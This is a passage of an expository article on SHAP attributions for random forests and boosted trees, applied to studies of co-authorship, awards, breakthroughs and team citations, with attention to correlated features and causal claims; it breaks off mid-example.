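# SHAP values for tree-ensemble classifiers in bibliometric and social-network studies: correlated features and causal claims

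## Tree ensembles, measures of researchers and networks, and Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, or features. Suppose a model gives two scientists a 70% chance of writing a paper together, when the average pair gets 20%. SHAP might assign 35 points of the 50-point gap to the co-authors they have in common and 15 to the closeness of their topics. Researchers who study science and social networks use these shares as a guide to what matters for citations, awards, grants and collaborations. Their models are often tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. The inputs often include several measures of nearly the same thing, which makes the shares harder to interpret than they look.

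### From one tree to many

A classifier is a rule, learned from past cases, that assigns a new case to a class. For example, a classifier might predict whether two researchers will co-author a paper in the next three years. Most classifiers first produce a probability, then use a cut-off, often one half, to convert it into a class.

A decision tree is a classifier in the form of a flow chart. The learning algorithm starts with all the training cases, splits them at the feature and threshold that best separate the two classes, and repeats the search within each resulting group. The best split is usually defined as the one that most reduces Gini impurity, with each group weighted by its size (Biau and Scornet, 2015, *A Random Forest Guided Tour*). The Gini impurity of a group is $2p_0p_1$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the two classes in it. For example, if half of 100 pairs of researchers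 later collaborated, the impurity is 0.5. A split that puts 45 of the 50 collaborating pairs in one group, along with 5 of the others, lowers the impurity to 0.18 in both groups. A new case follows the splits to a final group, called a leaf, and the tree predicts its probability of being positive as the share of positive training cases in that leaf.

A small tree is easy to read but seldom very accurate. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, judge that single trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, where random forests and boosted trees still dominate. Single trees are also unstable, because changing a few training cases can change the first split and everything below it.

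A random forest makes use of that instability. It grows many trees, 500 by default in the standard R package, and makes them differ through two kinds of randomness. First, each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, $N$ draws with replacement from the $N$ training cases, so some cases are drawn more than once. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) shows that about 37% are never drawn, because $(1-1/N)^N$ is close to $1/e$. Second, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features at every cut. For classification, the usual subset size is the square root of the number of features, so a model with 16 features chooses among four at a time.

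The statistician Leo Breiman published the bootstrap step alone in 1996 and added the feature subsets in 2001. *Kernels and Ensembles* (2007) explains the addition with a theorem of Breiman's that bounds a forest's error in terms of the strength of its trees and the correlation between them. Trees that had to choose among different features make different mistakes, some of which cancel when the trees are averaged. In Breiman's original version, each tree casts one vote for a class. The Python library scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities instead, which affects the units of SHAP values.

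Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, each correcting the sum of those before it. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, which describes one of the most popular implementations, write the model's output as

$$\hat{y}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the score in the leaf that case $x$ reaches in tree $k$. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error left on a case is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the current probability. Say the model starts at 0.5 for everyone, and the first tree gathers ten pairs in one leaf, eight of whom later collaborated. Their errors sum to $8(0.5)-2(0.5)=3$. XGBoost divides this by $10\times0.5\times0.5=2.5$ plus a penalty against overfitting, say 1, and the leaf's score comes out at about 0.86. It then shrinks the score, for instance to a tenth, so that no single tree dominates, and the next tree works on the errors that remain. These scores are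 not probabilities. As the guide scikit-learn's *Ensembles* explains, the trees in boosting predict a number even when the task is classification, and a final transformation turns their sum into a probability.

### Measures of researchers and of their networks

Such a model uses two kinds of features. Attribute features describe a person, a paper or a pair by its own properties. Publication count is the number of papers a researcher has published. Career age is the time between a researcher's first and most recent papers. The h-index is the largest number $h$ such that the researcher has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. For example, five papers with 25, 8, 5, 3 and 3 citations give an h-index of 3. To describe a pair, a study can add the two researchers' values, take the absolute difference between them, or measure how similar their topics are.

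Structural features come from the links of a network. In a co-authorship network, each node is an author, and a link joins two authors who have published together. The simplest structural feature is degree centrality, the number of an author's co-authors, which many programs divide by the largest number possible. Other features score a pair of authors using the links around them. *Interpretable Link Prediction in AI-Driven Cancer Research* (Mosallaie, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2025) uses such features to predict collaborations and defines the four below, where $\Gamma_x$ is the set of author $x$'s co-authors and bars around a set mean its number of members. The last column gives the values for two authors who have 4 and 5 co-authors and share two of them, where the two shared co-authors have 5 and 10 co-authors themselves.

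| Score | Formula | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | $\lvert\Gamma_x\cap\Gamma_y\rvert$ | 2 |
| Jaccard coefficient | $\lvert\Gamma_x\cap\Gamma_y\rvert \,/\, \lvert\Gamma_x\cup\Gamma_y\rvert$ | $2/(4+5-2)=2/7\approx0.29$ |
| Adamic-Adar index | $\sum_{z\in\Gamma_x\cap\Gamma_y} 1/\log\lvert\Gamma_z\rvert$ | $1/\ln 5+1/\ln 10\approx1.06$ |
| Preferential attachment | $\lvert\Gamma_x\rvert\,\lvert\Gamma_y\rvert$ | $4\times5=20$ |

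The Jaccard coefficient discounts the overlap between two people who each have many co-authors. The Adamic-Adar index gives more weight to a shared co-author who has few others, since such a co-author is better evidence of a common circle. (The table uses natural logarithms. Another base would multiply every score by the same constant, and a tree's thresholds would scale by the same factor.) Preferential attachment ignores the overlap and assumes that well-connected people attract more links.

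These features are closely related by definition. A pair of researchers with no shared co-author scores zero on all of the first three. Preferential attachment is the product of the two researchers' degrees, which also enter the denominator of the Jaccard coefficient. Among the attributes, an h-index cannot exceed the publication count, and both tend to rise with career age. A forest or a boosted model may split on any of these features, and when two carry the same information, the choice between them has little effect on accuracy.

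### Dividing a prediction

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how the players of a cooperative game should divide what they earn together. SHAP treats features as the players, and the gap between one prediction and the model's average prediction as the earnings.

In words, the rule is this. Put the features in some order and reveal their values to the model one at a time. After each step, note how far the prediction moved, and credit the move to the feature just revealed. Repeat for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit. In symbols, for feature $i$ among a set $N$ of $d$ features,

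$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ runs over the sets of features that could come before $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, so $v(N)$ is the full prediction and $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when $i$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

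Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the four axioms behind the formula:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gap, $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: the values for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the values for each.

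For a given value function, no other rule satisfies all four. Additivity is useful for tree ensembles because the Shapley values for a sum or average of trees are the sum or average of the values for each tree. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and reached the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. The list includes consistency, which requires that a feature's Shapley value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes no less than before, whatever the other inputs are.

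*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the arithmetic with a toy tree that predicts a risk score of 80 for people with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. All four combinations of the two symptoms are equally common, so the features are independent and the average prediction is 20. For someone with both symptoms, the expected score is 40 if only the fever is known, because half of people with a fever also cough. It is also 40 if only the cough is known.

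If fever is added first, the prediction rises from 20 to 40, and adding cough raises it to 80, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. If cough is added first, the credits swap. Each symptom averages 30 points, and the two averages sum to the gap of 60. Averaging is necessary because whichever symptom is added second gets the bonus for completing the pair. When Lundberg and colleagues showed this tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points, the most common answer was an equal split. This is mild support at best, because few people would divide the credit unequally in such a symmetrical case.

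In their second tree, the two symptoms are no longer symmetric because cough adds 10 points of its own. The predictions are 90 with both symptoms, 10 with cough alone and 0 otherwise, and the average is 25. For the person with both symptoms, the formula gives 35 points to cough and 30 to fever. Two older importance measures rank fever higher in this tree, even though cough clearly has the larger effect. One, gain, totals the improvement from all cuts on a feature, and the other counts the cuts.

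### From single cases to a ranking

Each SHAP value applies to one feature in one case. To rank features over a whole dataset, researchers usually use global importance, the mean of the absolute SHAP values. The first toy tree shows why they take absolute values. Fever's SHAP value is 30 for a person with both symptoms, 10 with fever alone, −30 with cough alone and −10 with neither. These values average to zero, as if fever had no effect, but their mean absolute value is 20. In the second tree, global importance is still 20 for fever, and it is 25 for cough.

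Global importance, the mean absolute SHAP value, does not show how a feature's effect is distributed across predictions. A feature that moves every prediction by 2 points has the same global importance as one that moves a tenth of them by 20 points and the rest not at all. In studies of science, a prize that very few people hold might show the second pattern.

The summary plot, or beeswarm plot, shows the distribution of SHAP values for each feature. Each row is a feature, with the highest global importance at the top, and each dot in the row is one case. A dot's horizontal position is its SHAP value, so the feature raised the prediction for cases to the right of zero. Dots pile up vertically where many cases have similar SHAP values. Colour shows the feature's value, usually red for high and blue for low. Colour and position together show the direction of the effect. Red dots on the right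 and blue dots on the left mean that high values of the feature go with higher predictions, whereas red dots on the left mean that high values lower the prediction.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) includes such a plot for a model of death risk in 14,407 Americans. Many medical measurements had low global importance but a long tail of dots to the right, because they had little effect on the prediction for most people and a large effect for a few. A bar chart of mean absolute values would have shown only short bars for these measurements.

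### Probability and log-odds

SHAP values have the same units as the model output they explain, and by default those units differ between random forests and boosted trees. According to the SHAP software's documentation, values for a scikit-learn random forest are in probability, so 0.05 means five percentage points. Values for XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosting library, are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. The units differ because a forest averages its trees' probabilities, while boosting sums its trees' scores on the log-odds scale and converts the total to a probability only at the end.

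A log-odds value has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to about 73%, but raises 1% to only about 2.7%. Collaboration data contain far more pairs who never work together than pairs who do, so many predicted probabilities are low unless the researchers rebalance the sample. An importance of 0.3 in log-odds from a boosted model therefore cannot be treated as ten times an importance of 0.03 in probability from a forest.

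The choice of unit, raw score or probability, can also change the ranking of features. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows summary plots of one model in both units, and the most important features appear in a different order. This is partly because a feature's effect on the probability depends on where the other features have already put the prediction. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows this for a simple model whose raw score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. In that model, a feature's Shapley value depends on the other features' values when it is measured in probability, but not when it is measured in raw score.

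Averaging log-odds also gives a different result from averaging probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of log-odds that are 0 or 4 with equal chance. Their mean is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, but the two probabilities, 50% and 98%, average 74%. Every $v(S)$ with a missing feature is an average of this kind, so Shapley values computed in log-odds generally differ from those computed in probability, and neither set can be converted exactly into the other afterwards. For boosted trees, the SHAP software can compute values directly in probability if the user supplies background data to stand in for missing features.

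### What the formula leaves open when features are correlated

In the fever example, $v(\text{fever})$ was easy to find because cough was equally likely to be present or absent, whether or not the patient had a fever. Bibliometric features are harder to handle because they are not independent in this way. Suppose a model uses the h-index and the publication count. To compute $v(S)$ when only the h-index is known, and is 20, we still have to put some publication count into the trees.

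Marginal SHAP draws publication counts from all researchers in the data. Some of them have written only three papers, and nobody with three papers can have an h-index of 20, so the average includes predictions for researchers who cannot exist. Conditional SHAP draws only from researchers whose h-index is 20. Every combination is then possible, but the h-index is also credited for what it reveals about the publication count. The same choice arises with network scores, where the dependence can be exact, since a Jaccard coefficient of zero means that the number of common neighbours is also zero.

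The Shapley formula takes the value function $v$ as given, and the axioms hold for any $v$, so neither determines which version to use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, then approximated them by assuming independent features, which simplifies the computation. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent. With correlated features, the same model and prediction can have two different sets of SHAP values, each of which adds up correctly and satisfies every axiom.

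## How studies of science and networks use SHAP

Bibliometric researchers often publish SHAP rankings without stating whether they used the marginal or the conditional version, but they tend to make definite causal claims from those rankings, writing of factors that "drive" collaborations or bring a team citations. Whether the evidence supports these claims depends largely on information that is not in the ranking, such as how the researchers chose their cases and measured their features.

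Researchers were predicting collaborations well before SHAP existed. Mosallaie and colleagues recount that in 2003 David Liben-Nowell and Jon Kleinberg tested simple scores, such as the number of common neighbours, on five co-authorship networks. By 2007 other groups had combined several scores in trained classifiers. Models for finding scientific breakthroughs also predate SHAP. *Interpretable XGBoost‑SHAP machine learning model for identifying scientific breakthroughs* (Sheng, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a random forest from 2016 that used data on papers, journals, authors and citations to look for breakthroughs early. Researchers later added SHAP to such models. *An explainable artificial-intelligence-based approach to investigating factors that influence the citation* (Ha, 2022) applies it to a model trained with CatBoost, another gradient-boosting library, on about 33 million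 publications from the Scopus database. Of the 14 factors, the journal or conference that published the paper ranked first, ahead of the year of publication.

### Co-authorship in AI-driven cancer research

The study of collaborations that Mosallaie and colleagues posted in December 2025 is a good example to follow in full because it reports its design and scores in detail. The researchers searched Scopus for publications from 2000 to 2017 that mentioned cancer together with a term such as "machine learning" or "neural network", and found 7,738 publications by 46,644 authors, with 123,054 co-authorship links between those authors.

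They tried to predict three outcomes for a pair of authors. A new link joins two people who have not published together before, a persistent link continues an earlier collaboration, and a discontinued link is an earlier collaboration that stops. Features came from a four-year input window and outcomes from the three years after it. In the journal version, published by Mosallaie and colleagues in 2026, the first network takes its features from 2000–2003 and its outcomes from 2004–2006. Both windows then move forward one year at a time, ending at 2011–2014 and 2015–2017. This produces 12 networks for each outcome, or 36 in all. Neighbouring networks share three of their four input years, so the 12 are far from independent tests.

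The study included only authors who published in both windows, so a discontinued link means that two people both stayed active in the field but stopped publishing together.

Each pair of authors had 18 features. The attribute features were the similarity of the two authors' topics, the number of journals and conferences they had in common, and the sum and difference of their career ages, publication counts and degree centralities. The structural features included common neighbours, the Jaccard coefficient, the Adamic-Adar index and preferential attachment, along with a version of each weighted by how many papers co-authors have written together. Two other features were the shortest path between the two authors and a "collaboration weight", to which each joint paper with $n$ authors adds $1/(n-1)$, so a two-author paper adds 1 and an eleven-author paper adds 0.1.

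Mosallaie and colleagues computed all of these features from the 7,738 publications alone, which changes what some of them measure. "Seniority" is closer to time spent in AI-driven cancer research than to career length. An oncologist with 30 years of papers who first used machine learning in 2012 would have a career age of zero that year. Likewise, two people who had written ten papers together on other subjects could appear as a new link.

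The team trained four classifiers on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%. Besides a random forest and XGBoost, they used a single decision tree and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. They balanced the two classes by randomly discarding cases from the larger one. The table gives each model's average recall and average AUC (area under the ROC curve). Recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUCs for persistent links are averages over the 12 networks.

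| Recall / AUC | New links | Persistent links | Discontinued links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.81 |

The models clearly did better than guessing. In the fifth network for new links, the forest's average precision (the share of its predicted links that are real, summarized across all cut-offs) was 0.74, compared with 0.04 for guessing.

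The random forest ranked third of four in recall for persistent links, behind logistic regression and XGBoost, although according to the abstract it had the highest recall for all three outcomes. In the journal version, Mosallaie and colleagues go further and report that the forest had the highest recall and AUC in every time window, but XGBoost had a higher AUC for persistent links in three of the 12 windows.

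These gaps are too small to matter for prediction, but they leave it unclear which model the SHAP values describe. The researchers applied SHAP to the "best-performing model" for each outcome without naming it. For persistent links, logistic regression has the highest recall and the random forest has the highest AUC.

Some of the test sets also look very small. For new links in network 3, the four classifiers had recalls of 0.41, 0.76, 0.94 and 0.88. The smallest number of true new links that could produce all four scores is 17, and the scores in the other networks fit totals of about 18 to 31. If 17 is right, the forest correctly predicted only one more new link than XGBoost in network 3.

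### Six versions of one count

Mosallaie and colleagues show SHAP results for two of the 12 networks for each outcome. For new links they chose networks 2 and 5, where the forest had its best average precision. Their list of key predictors has 11 entries:

- the Jaccard coefficient, the Adamic-Adar index and the number of common neighbours, each in a weighted and an unweighted version
- preferential attachment, also in both versions
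- the similarity of the two authors' topics
- the sum and the difference of their publication counts.

The first six all measure shared co-authors, as the researchers point out. The weighted versions add information to the plain ones only where people have published together repeatedly. For example, the two authors in the earlier table have 4 and 5 co-authors and share two of them. If every pair of co-authors in the network had written exactly one paper together, their weighted number of common neighbours would be 2, the same as the plain count. Their weighted Jaccard coefficient would be $2/(4+5)=2/9$ instead of $2/7$, because its denominator counts the shared co-authors twice. But in such a network the plain coefficient is always $w/(1-w)$, where $w$ is the weighted one, so both put all pairs in the same order and a tree could make the same splits on either.

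In the journal version, Mosallaie and colleagues call these features "conceptually related" and say they kept them all because each captures a different aspect of closeness. They do not report how well a model would have performed with only one or two of these features. They also do not name the type of SHAP used or discuss how correlated features affect the values in either version. So although the list includes both shared co-authors and topic similarity, readers cannot tell from it which of the two the model relied on more. Comparing them would require a single value for the six shared-co-author features together.

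The choice of networks for persistent links is harder to follow, because the researchers picked networks 7 and 11 as the ones where the models performed best, but all four classifiers had a higher AUC and average precision in network 1. The key features in networks 7 and 11 included publication counts, topic similarity, career age, collaboration weight and several of the network scores. Topic similarity, collaboration weight and shared co-authors raised the predicted chance that a collaboration would continue, while high combined publication counts and long combined careers lowered it.

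### The same label, reversed

For discontinued links, the signs reversed. High publication counts and long careers raised the prediction, while collaboration weight lowered it. Mosallaie and colleagues present this as a second finding, writing that productivity "negatively affects persistent co-authorship" and "positively correlates with discontinuation".

However, the two outcomes are one outcome coded in opposite ways. For persistent links, 1 means that the collaboration continued and 0 that it stopped. For discontinued links, 1 means that it stopped and 0 that it continued. If a model gives a pair a probability $p$ of continuing, the same model gives it a probability $1-p$ of stopping. Every value $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula becomes $1-v(S)$, so the change from adding a feature keeps its size and switches its sign:

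$$[1-v(S\cup\{i\})]-[1-v(S)]=-[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)].$$

The same is true of log-odds, because the log-odds of $1-p$ are the negative of the log-odds of $p$. Every SHAP value therefore changes sign in any dataset, so the opposite signs for productivity and seniority add no evidence about why collaborations end beyond what the results for persistent links already provided.

The persistent and discontinued labels mirror each other, which allows a check on the models. Reversing both the labels and the predictions leaves the AUC unchanged, so the two versions of a network should have the same AUC if they contain the same pairs and use the same training and test data. In network 4, the forest's AUC was 0.80 for persistent links and 0.70 for discontinued ones. In network 1, the AUCs for logistic regression were 0.82 and 0.67. The researchers evidently trained the two versions separately, and gaps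 this large suggest that the results depend a good deal on which cases fell into the training and test sets.

The features for shared co-authors did not reverse cleanly. In networks 7 and 11, the Jaccard coefficient and the Adamic-Adar index raised the chance of a persistent link. In networks 3 and 8, used for discontinued links, the shared-co-author features had no consistent direction. Mosallaie and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship is "complex and context-dependent". It could also come from the different years, or from models that divide credit differently among near-identical features each time they are trained. The article does not report SHAP results for both codings of the same network, so readers cannot tell these explanations apart.

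Two of the broader conclusions have other problems. The researchers suggest that prolific authors leave old partners because they seek new ones, but in their results for new links, publication counts mostly lowered the predicted chance that a link would form. In the journal version, Mosallaie and colleagues also argue that similar seniority helps to start and sustain collaborations, consistent with homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate. The model included the difference in career age, but this is not among the key predictors they list for any of the three outcomes. They do list the sum of the two career ages, which does not measure similarity.

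### Awards and the choice of comparison group

The problem of overlapping features is even clearer in a study of academic awards. *Predicting Academic Award Recognition Across Disciplines* (Qabil, Mukhtiar et al., 2026) compared 2,219 winners of awards from professional societies with 2,227 other researchers in computer science, neuroscience, mathematics and civil engineering. All 32 features were indices based on researchers' publications and citations, and many were variants of the h-index. For example, the normalized h-index divides the h-index by the number of publications, and the h²-index is the largest number $k$ such that $k$ papers have at least $k^2$ citations each. In each field, between 76 and 92 of the 496 pairs of indices had a correlation above 0.90.

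Qabil and colleagues discuss this overlap and argue that it does not invalidate SHAP, because Shapley values average over all subsets of features. They still advise readers to treat nearly identical indices as a group, but they mostly interpret the indices one at a time themselves, except for the h² variants. In neuroscience, for example, they attribute the high rank of the w-index, which counts papers with very many citations, to the field's culture of landmark publications.

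They tried eight classifiers and used SHAP to explain the best one in each field. XGBoost performed best in neuroscience and mathematics, and a support vector machine, which separates the classes with the widest possible margin, performed best in the other two fields. Only two of the four SHAP rankings therefore describe a tree ensemble. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.70 in computer science to 0.78 in mathematics, and their AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.88. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) and recall.

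According to the abstract, SHAP "consistently identified" four kinds of index as dominant across fields: the normalized h-index, the h² family, the q²-index (which combines the h-index with career length) and the g-index (which gives extra weight to highly cited papers). The table of the top five indices in each field is less consistent. An h² index appears in three fields, the normalized h-index and the q²-index in two each, and the g-index only in civil engineering. No index makes the top five in every field, which is unsurprising with so many near-duplicates in the model.

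A more basic doubt is whether the comparison group was matched as described. Qabil and colleagues report that they matched each award winner with a researcher whose publication count was within 20% of the winner's. If so, the two groups' average counts could not differ by more than 20%. The averages are close in computer science. But in mathematics the winners averaged 136 publications and the others 49, while in civil engineering the winners averaged 44 and the others 173. In neuroscience the averages were 138 and 99. The matching must have failed, or the researchers abandoned it, in three of the four fields.

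This affects the rankings because many of the indices depend on the number of publications. In civil engineering, publication count ranks first. Qabil and colleagues attribute this to an applied research culture that expects sustained output, but the winners in their data published about a quarter as much as the others. Global importance has no sign, so a feature can rank first because low values of it predict the outcome. The high rank here may reflect how the researchers assembled the comparison group more than what engineering societies reward.

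### Breakthroughs

Sheng and colleagues set up their comparison more carefully, using two datasets. They treated papers that won their authors a Nobel or Lasker Prize as breakthroughs. In Dataset 1, they compared 756 such papers with 4,219 others by the same researchers. In Dataset 2, they compared 765 with 3,791 others from the same journals and years. XGBoost had an F1 of 0.613 and an AUC of 0.898 on Dataset 1, and an F1 of 0.611 and an AUC of 0.880 on Dataset 2.

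The choice of comparison papers limits what any importance measure can detect. In Dataset 2, a breakthrough and its matches come from the same journal, so the journal's impact factor can hardly distinguish them. In Dataset 1, the impact factor can distinguish them, but the matching largely removes differences between famous and unknown scientists. The impact factor could therefore rank low in one dataset and high in the other without contradiction.

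The model used 62 features, covering a paper's references, its authors, the paper and its journal, and its citations over the next five years. It can therefore identify a breakthrough only some years after publication. The article ranks the features by XGBoost's built-in importance measure and gives the SHAP ranking in an online appendix. In the printed ranking, the top feature is $N_i$, with a score of 0.159 against 0.039 for the next. $N_i$ is a part of the disruption index that counts later papers citing the work but none of its references. Four more of the top ten describe citations after publication, and another four describe the authors' earlier records, such as the highest h-index on the team. The remaining one is the journal's 2021 impact factor, which was used even for papers published decades earlier.

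Sheng and colleagues checked their ranking against SHAP and logistic regression. All three methods ranked five features, including $N_i$, near the top, and about 85% of the features that were statistically significant in the logistic regression had the same direction in SHAP. This agreement shows that the pattern does not depend on one way of measuring importance, and few similar studies include such a check. But all three methods used the same data and features, so a factor missing from the data, such as the originality of the idea, could have biased them all in the same way.

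SHAP values for a single paper show how local and global explanations can differ. The model was most confident about a 2007 paper in *Nature* on reprogramming cells, part of the work for which Shinya Yamanaka won a Lasker award. The paper had 1,166 citations in five years. The largest contribution, 1.85, came from the number of connections in the network of papers citing it, a feature that was only eighth in the built-in ranking. Publication in *Nature* added 0.50. Its authors' citation record, fourth in the built-in ranking, lowered the prediction by 0.57.

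### Teams and citations

Two studies from the University of Texas at Austin and its partners examine the make-up of research teams. In *Decoding Patterns of Data Generation Teams for Clinical and Scientific Success*, Xu, Sembay and colleagues (2025) studied 1,699 papers describing biomedical datasets, all from one journal's special database issues. They trained an XGBoost model to predict whether a paper's citations, adjusted for field and year, would be above the sample average (F1 0.72, AUC 0.788). A second model predicted whether the paper had an above-average chance of being useful in clinical trials and guidelines (F1 0.70, AUC 0.714). An earlier machine-learning model had estimated that chance, so the SHAP values for the second model explain its predictions of another model's output.

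Team size had the highest global importance for citations, at 0.68 in log-odds. An upward shift of that size moves a paper's predicted chance of high citations from 50% to about 66%. In the most extreme case, team size added 2.8, which would move it from 50% to 94%. Team size showed no clear pattern for clinical use, although the abstract describes the relationship as "inverse". Higher career age, by contrast, was associated with more citations but less clinical use.

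The results on race show that overlapping features can be hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues used both the proportion of Asian, Black and Hispanic authors and an entropy score for racial diversity, which is highest when a team is evenly mixed. Higher diversity was associated with more citations, but a larger proportion of Asian, Black and Hispanic authors was associated with fewer. Both features are calculated from the same author counts, and adding one Asian author to a mostly White team raises both. The results may reflect a real difference between mixed teams and teams with few White members, or the model may have split one weak pattern between two related features. A breakdown of citations by team composition would help distinguish between these explanations, but the article does not give one.

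Xu, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues used a much larger sample of 1,675,035 computer-science papers from 1980 to 2020, and treated each as the work of a team. They started with about 3.7 million papers and dropped those for which they could not infer the authors' gender or race. Their XGBoost model predicted whether a paper would get at least five citations (the average) within five years, which about a quarter of the papers did.

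The features were grouped into team composition, which covered size, gender, race, country and links with industry, and team structure. Structure consisted of the average and the inequality of five measures of the members' standing: career age, citations, h-index, number of earlier collaborators and number of earlier papers. Xu, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues concluded that structure matters more for predicting citations. Comparing the groups is sensible because the five measures of standing overlap heavily. But structure had ten features and composition only five, and some of structure's predictive power could simply come from experienced authors scoring higher on all five measures.

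### Claims about models, data and decisions

All of these studies describe a model, describe associations in the data, and recommend what people should do, often within the same paragraph. These three kinds of claim need different evidence, and SHAP provides only part of it.

The claim that team size shifted the log-odds by 0.68 on average in Xu and colleagues' model describes the model. If they computed the values correctly, the claim would be true even if team size had no effect on actual citations. To interpret it, a reader needs to know which model SHAP explained and which value function the researchers used. Sheng and colleagues describe $v(S)$ as the output of a model trained afresh on the features in $S$, whereas SHAP software for trees explains a single trained model. If the description and the calculation differ, it is hard to tell exactly what the claim means.

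Mosallaie and colleagues write that pairs with longer careers are more prone to end their collaborations, which is a claim about associations among real authors. One could test it without SHAP by comparing how often senior and junior pairs end their collaborations. SHAP instead splits credit for a model's predictions among 18 overlapping features, so its values can differ from the simple comparison in size and even in sign. It is most useful here for finding patterns to check, especially curves and interactions that a table of averages would miss. The civil engineering results show why the check matters, because the explanation for the high rank of publication counts conflicts with the averages in the same article.

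The studies make two kinds of recommendation, and the first uses the model only as a filter. Qabil and colleagues propose that a grant committee could rank a large pool of candidates by predicted chance of an award and then examine the top tenth in detail. Sheng and colleagues suggest that databases could pick out potentially outstanding papers. A filter needs accurate predictions on realistic data, but no knowledge of causes. The award model was trained on equal numbers of winners and non-winners. In a population where 1% of mathematicians win awards, its recall of 0.78 and false-positive rate of about 0.21 would mean that only roughly 4 in 100 of those it flagged were actual winners. (The article's table gives 12%, which does not follow from its formula.) Qabil and colleagues warn against using the model to make decisions, and note that researchers might start to inflate whichever indices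 raise their predicted chances.

Other recommendations tell people to change something, so they require an estimate of the causal effect of that change. Ha concludes from the ranking of 14 factors that "selecting the right journal/conference is the most important". But a strong paper is more likely to get into a leading journal and to attract citations wherever it appears, so paper quality is a likely confounder. The journal could rank first in the model even if moving a given paper to a better journal gained it few citations.

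Xu and colleagues state repeatedly that their results are correlations and call for causal methods in future work, but in the same conclusion they offer "strategic insights for forming teams". Xu, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues likewise hope to show how to form the best scientific teams, and they list male-dominated teams among those that "can bring higher team citations". In the biomedical study, a higher proportion of women was associated with more citations. These results are compatible as descriptions of two models trained on different fields with different features, but using them to decide whom to recruit would lead to opposite choices.

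## What it means to leave a feature out

The Shapley formula needs a prediction for every subset of the features, but a tree that splits on publication count cannot classify a researcher whose count is missing. The value function $v(S)$ specifies what replaces the missing count. Once analysts have chosen $v$, the model and the formula determine every SHAP value.

### Two ways to fill the gap

Let $f$ be the trained model, $x$ the case to explain, $x_S$ its known values, $\bar S$ the set of missing features and $X$ a random case from the data. The marginal and conditional value functions are

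$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, describes the marginal and conditional versions as operations on a table with one row per case. The marginal version keeps every row, overwrites the known columns with the values of the case being explained, and averages the model's predictions. The conditional version keeps only the rows that already match the case in the known columns and averages the predictions for those. The two versions can differ only when some features are known and others are missing.

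They agree when the features are independent. For features with a probability density $p$, the conditional version is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\int f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,dx_{\bar S},$$

and the marginal version is the same integral with $p(x_{\bar S})$ in place of $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$. If the known features carry no information about the missing ones, the two densities are equal, and so are the integrals. This is why the fever and cough example had only one answer.

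An older approach, described in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), trains a new model on every subset of the features. For the 18 features in the cancer-research study, this would require $2^{18}=262{,}144$ models. Sheng and colleagues describe $v(S)$ this way, but their 62 features would require $2^{62}\approx 4.6\times10^{18}$ models, so they almost certainly computed something else.

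### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose A means "this pair has many shared co-authors" and B means "this pair has a high Adamic-Adar score". Each is true for half of all pairs, and they agree for 90% of pairs. So 45% of pairs have both, 45% have neither, 5% have only A, and 5% have only B. A simple model predicts 1 if A is true and 0 if it is not, and ignores B.

Take a pair with both. The prediction is 1 and the average is 0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5 to divide.

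| Known features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for B differs. Marginal SHAP draws A from all pairs, half of which have it. Conditional SHAP draws A from pairs that have B, and 90% of those have A. Averaging over the two orders gives

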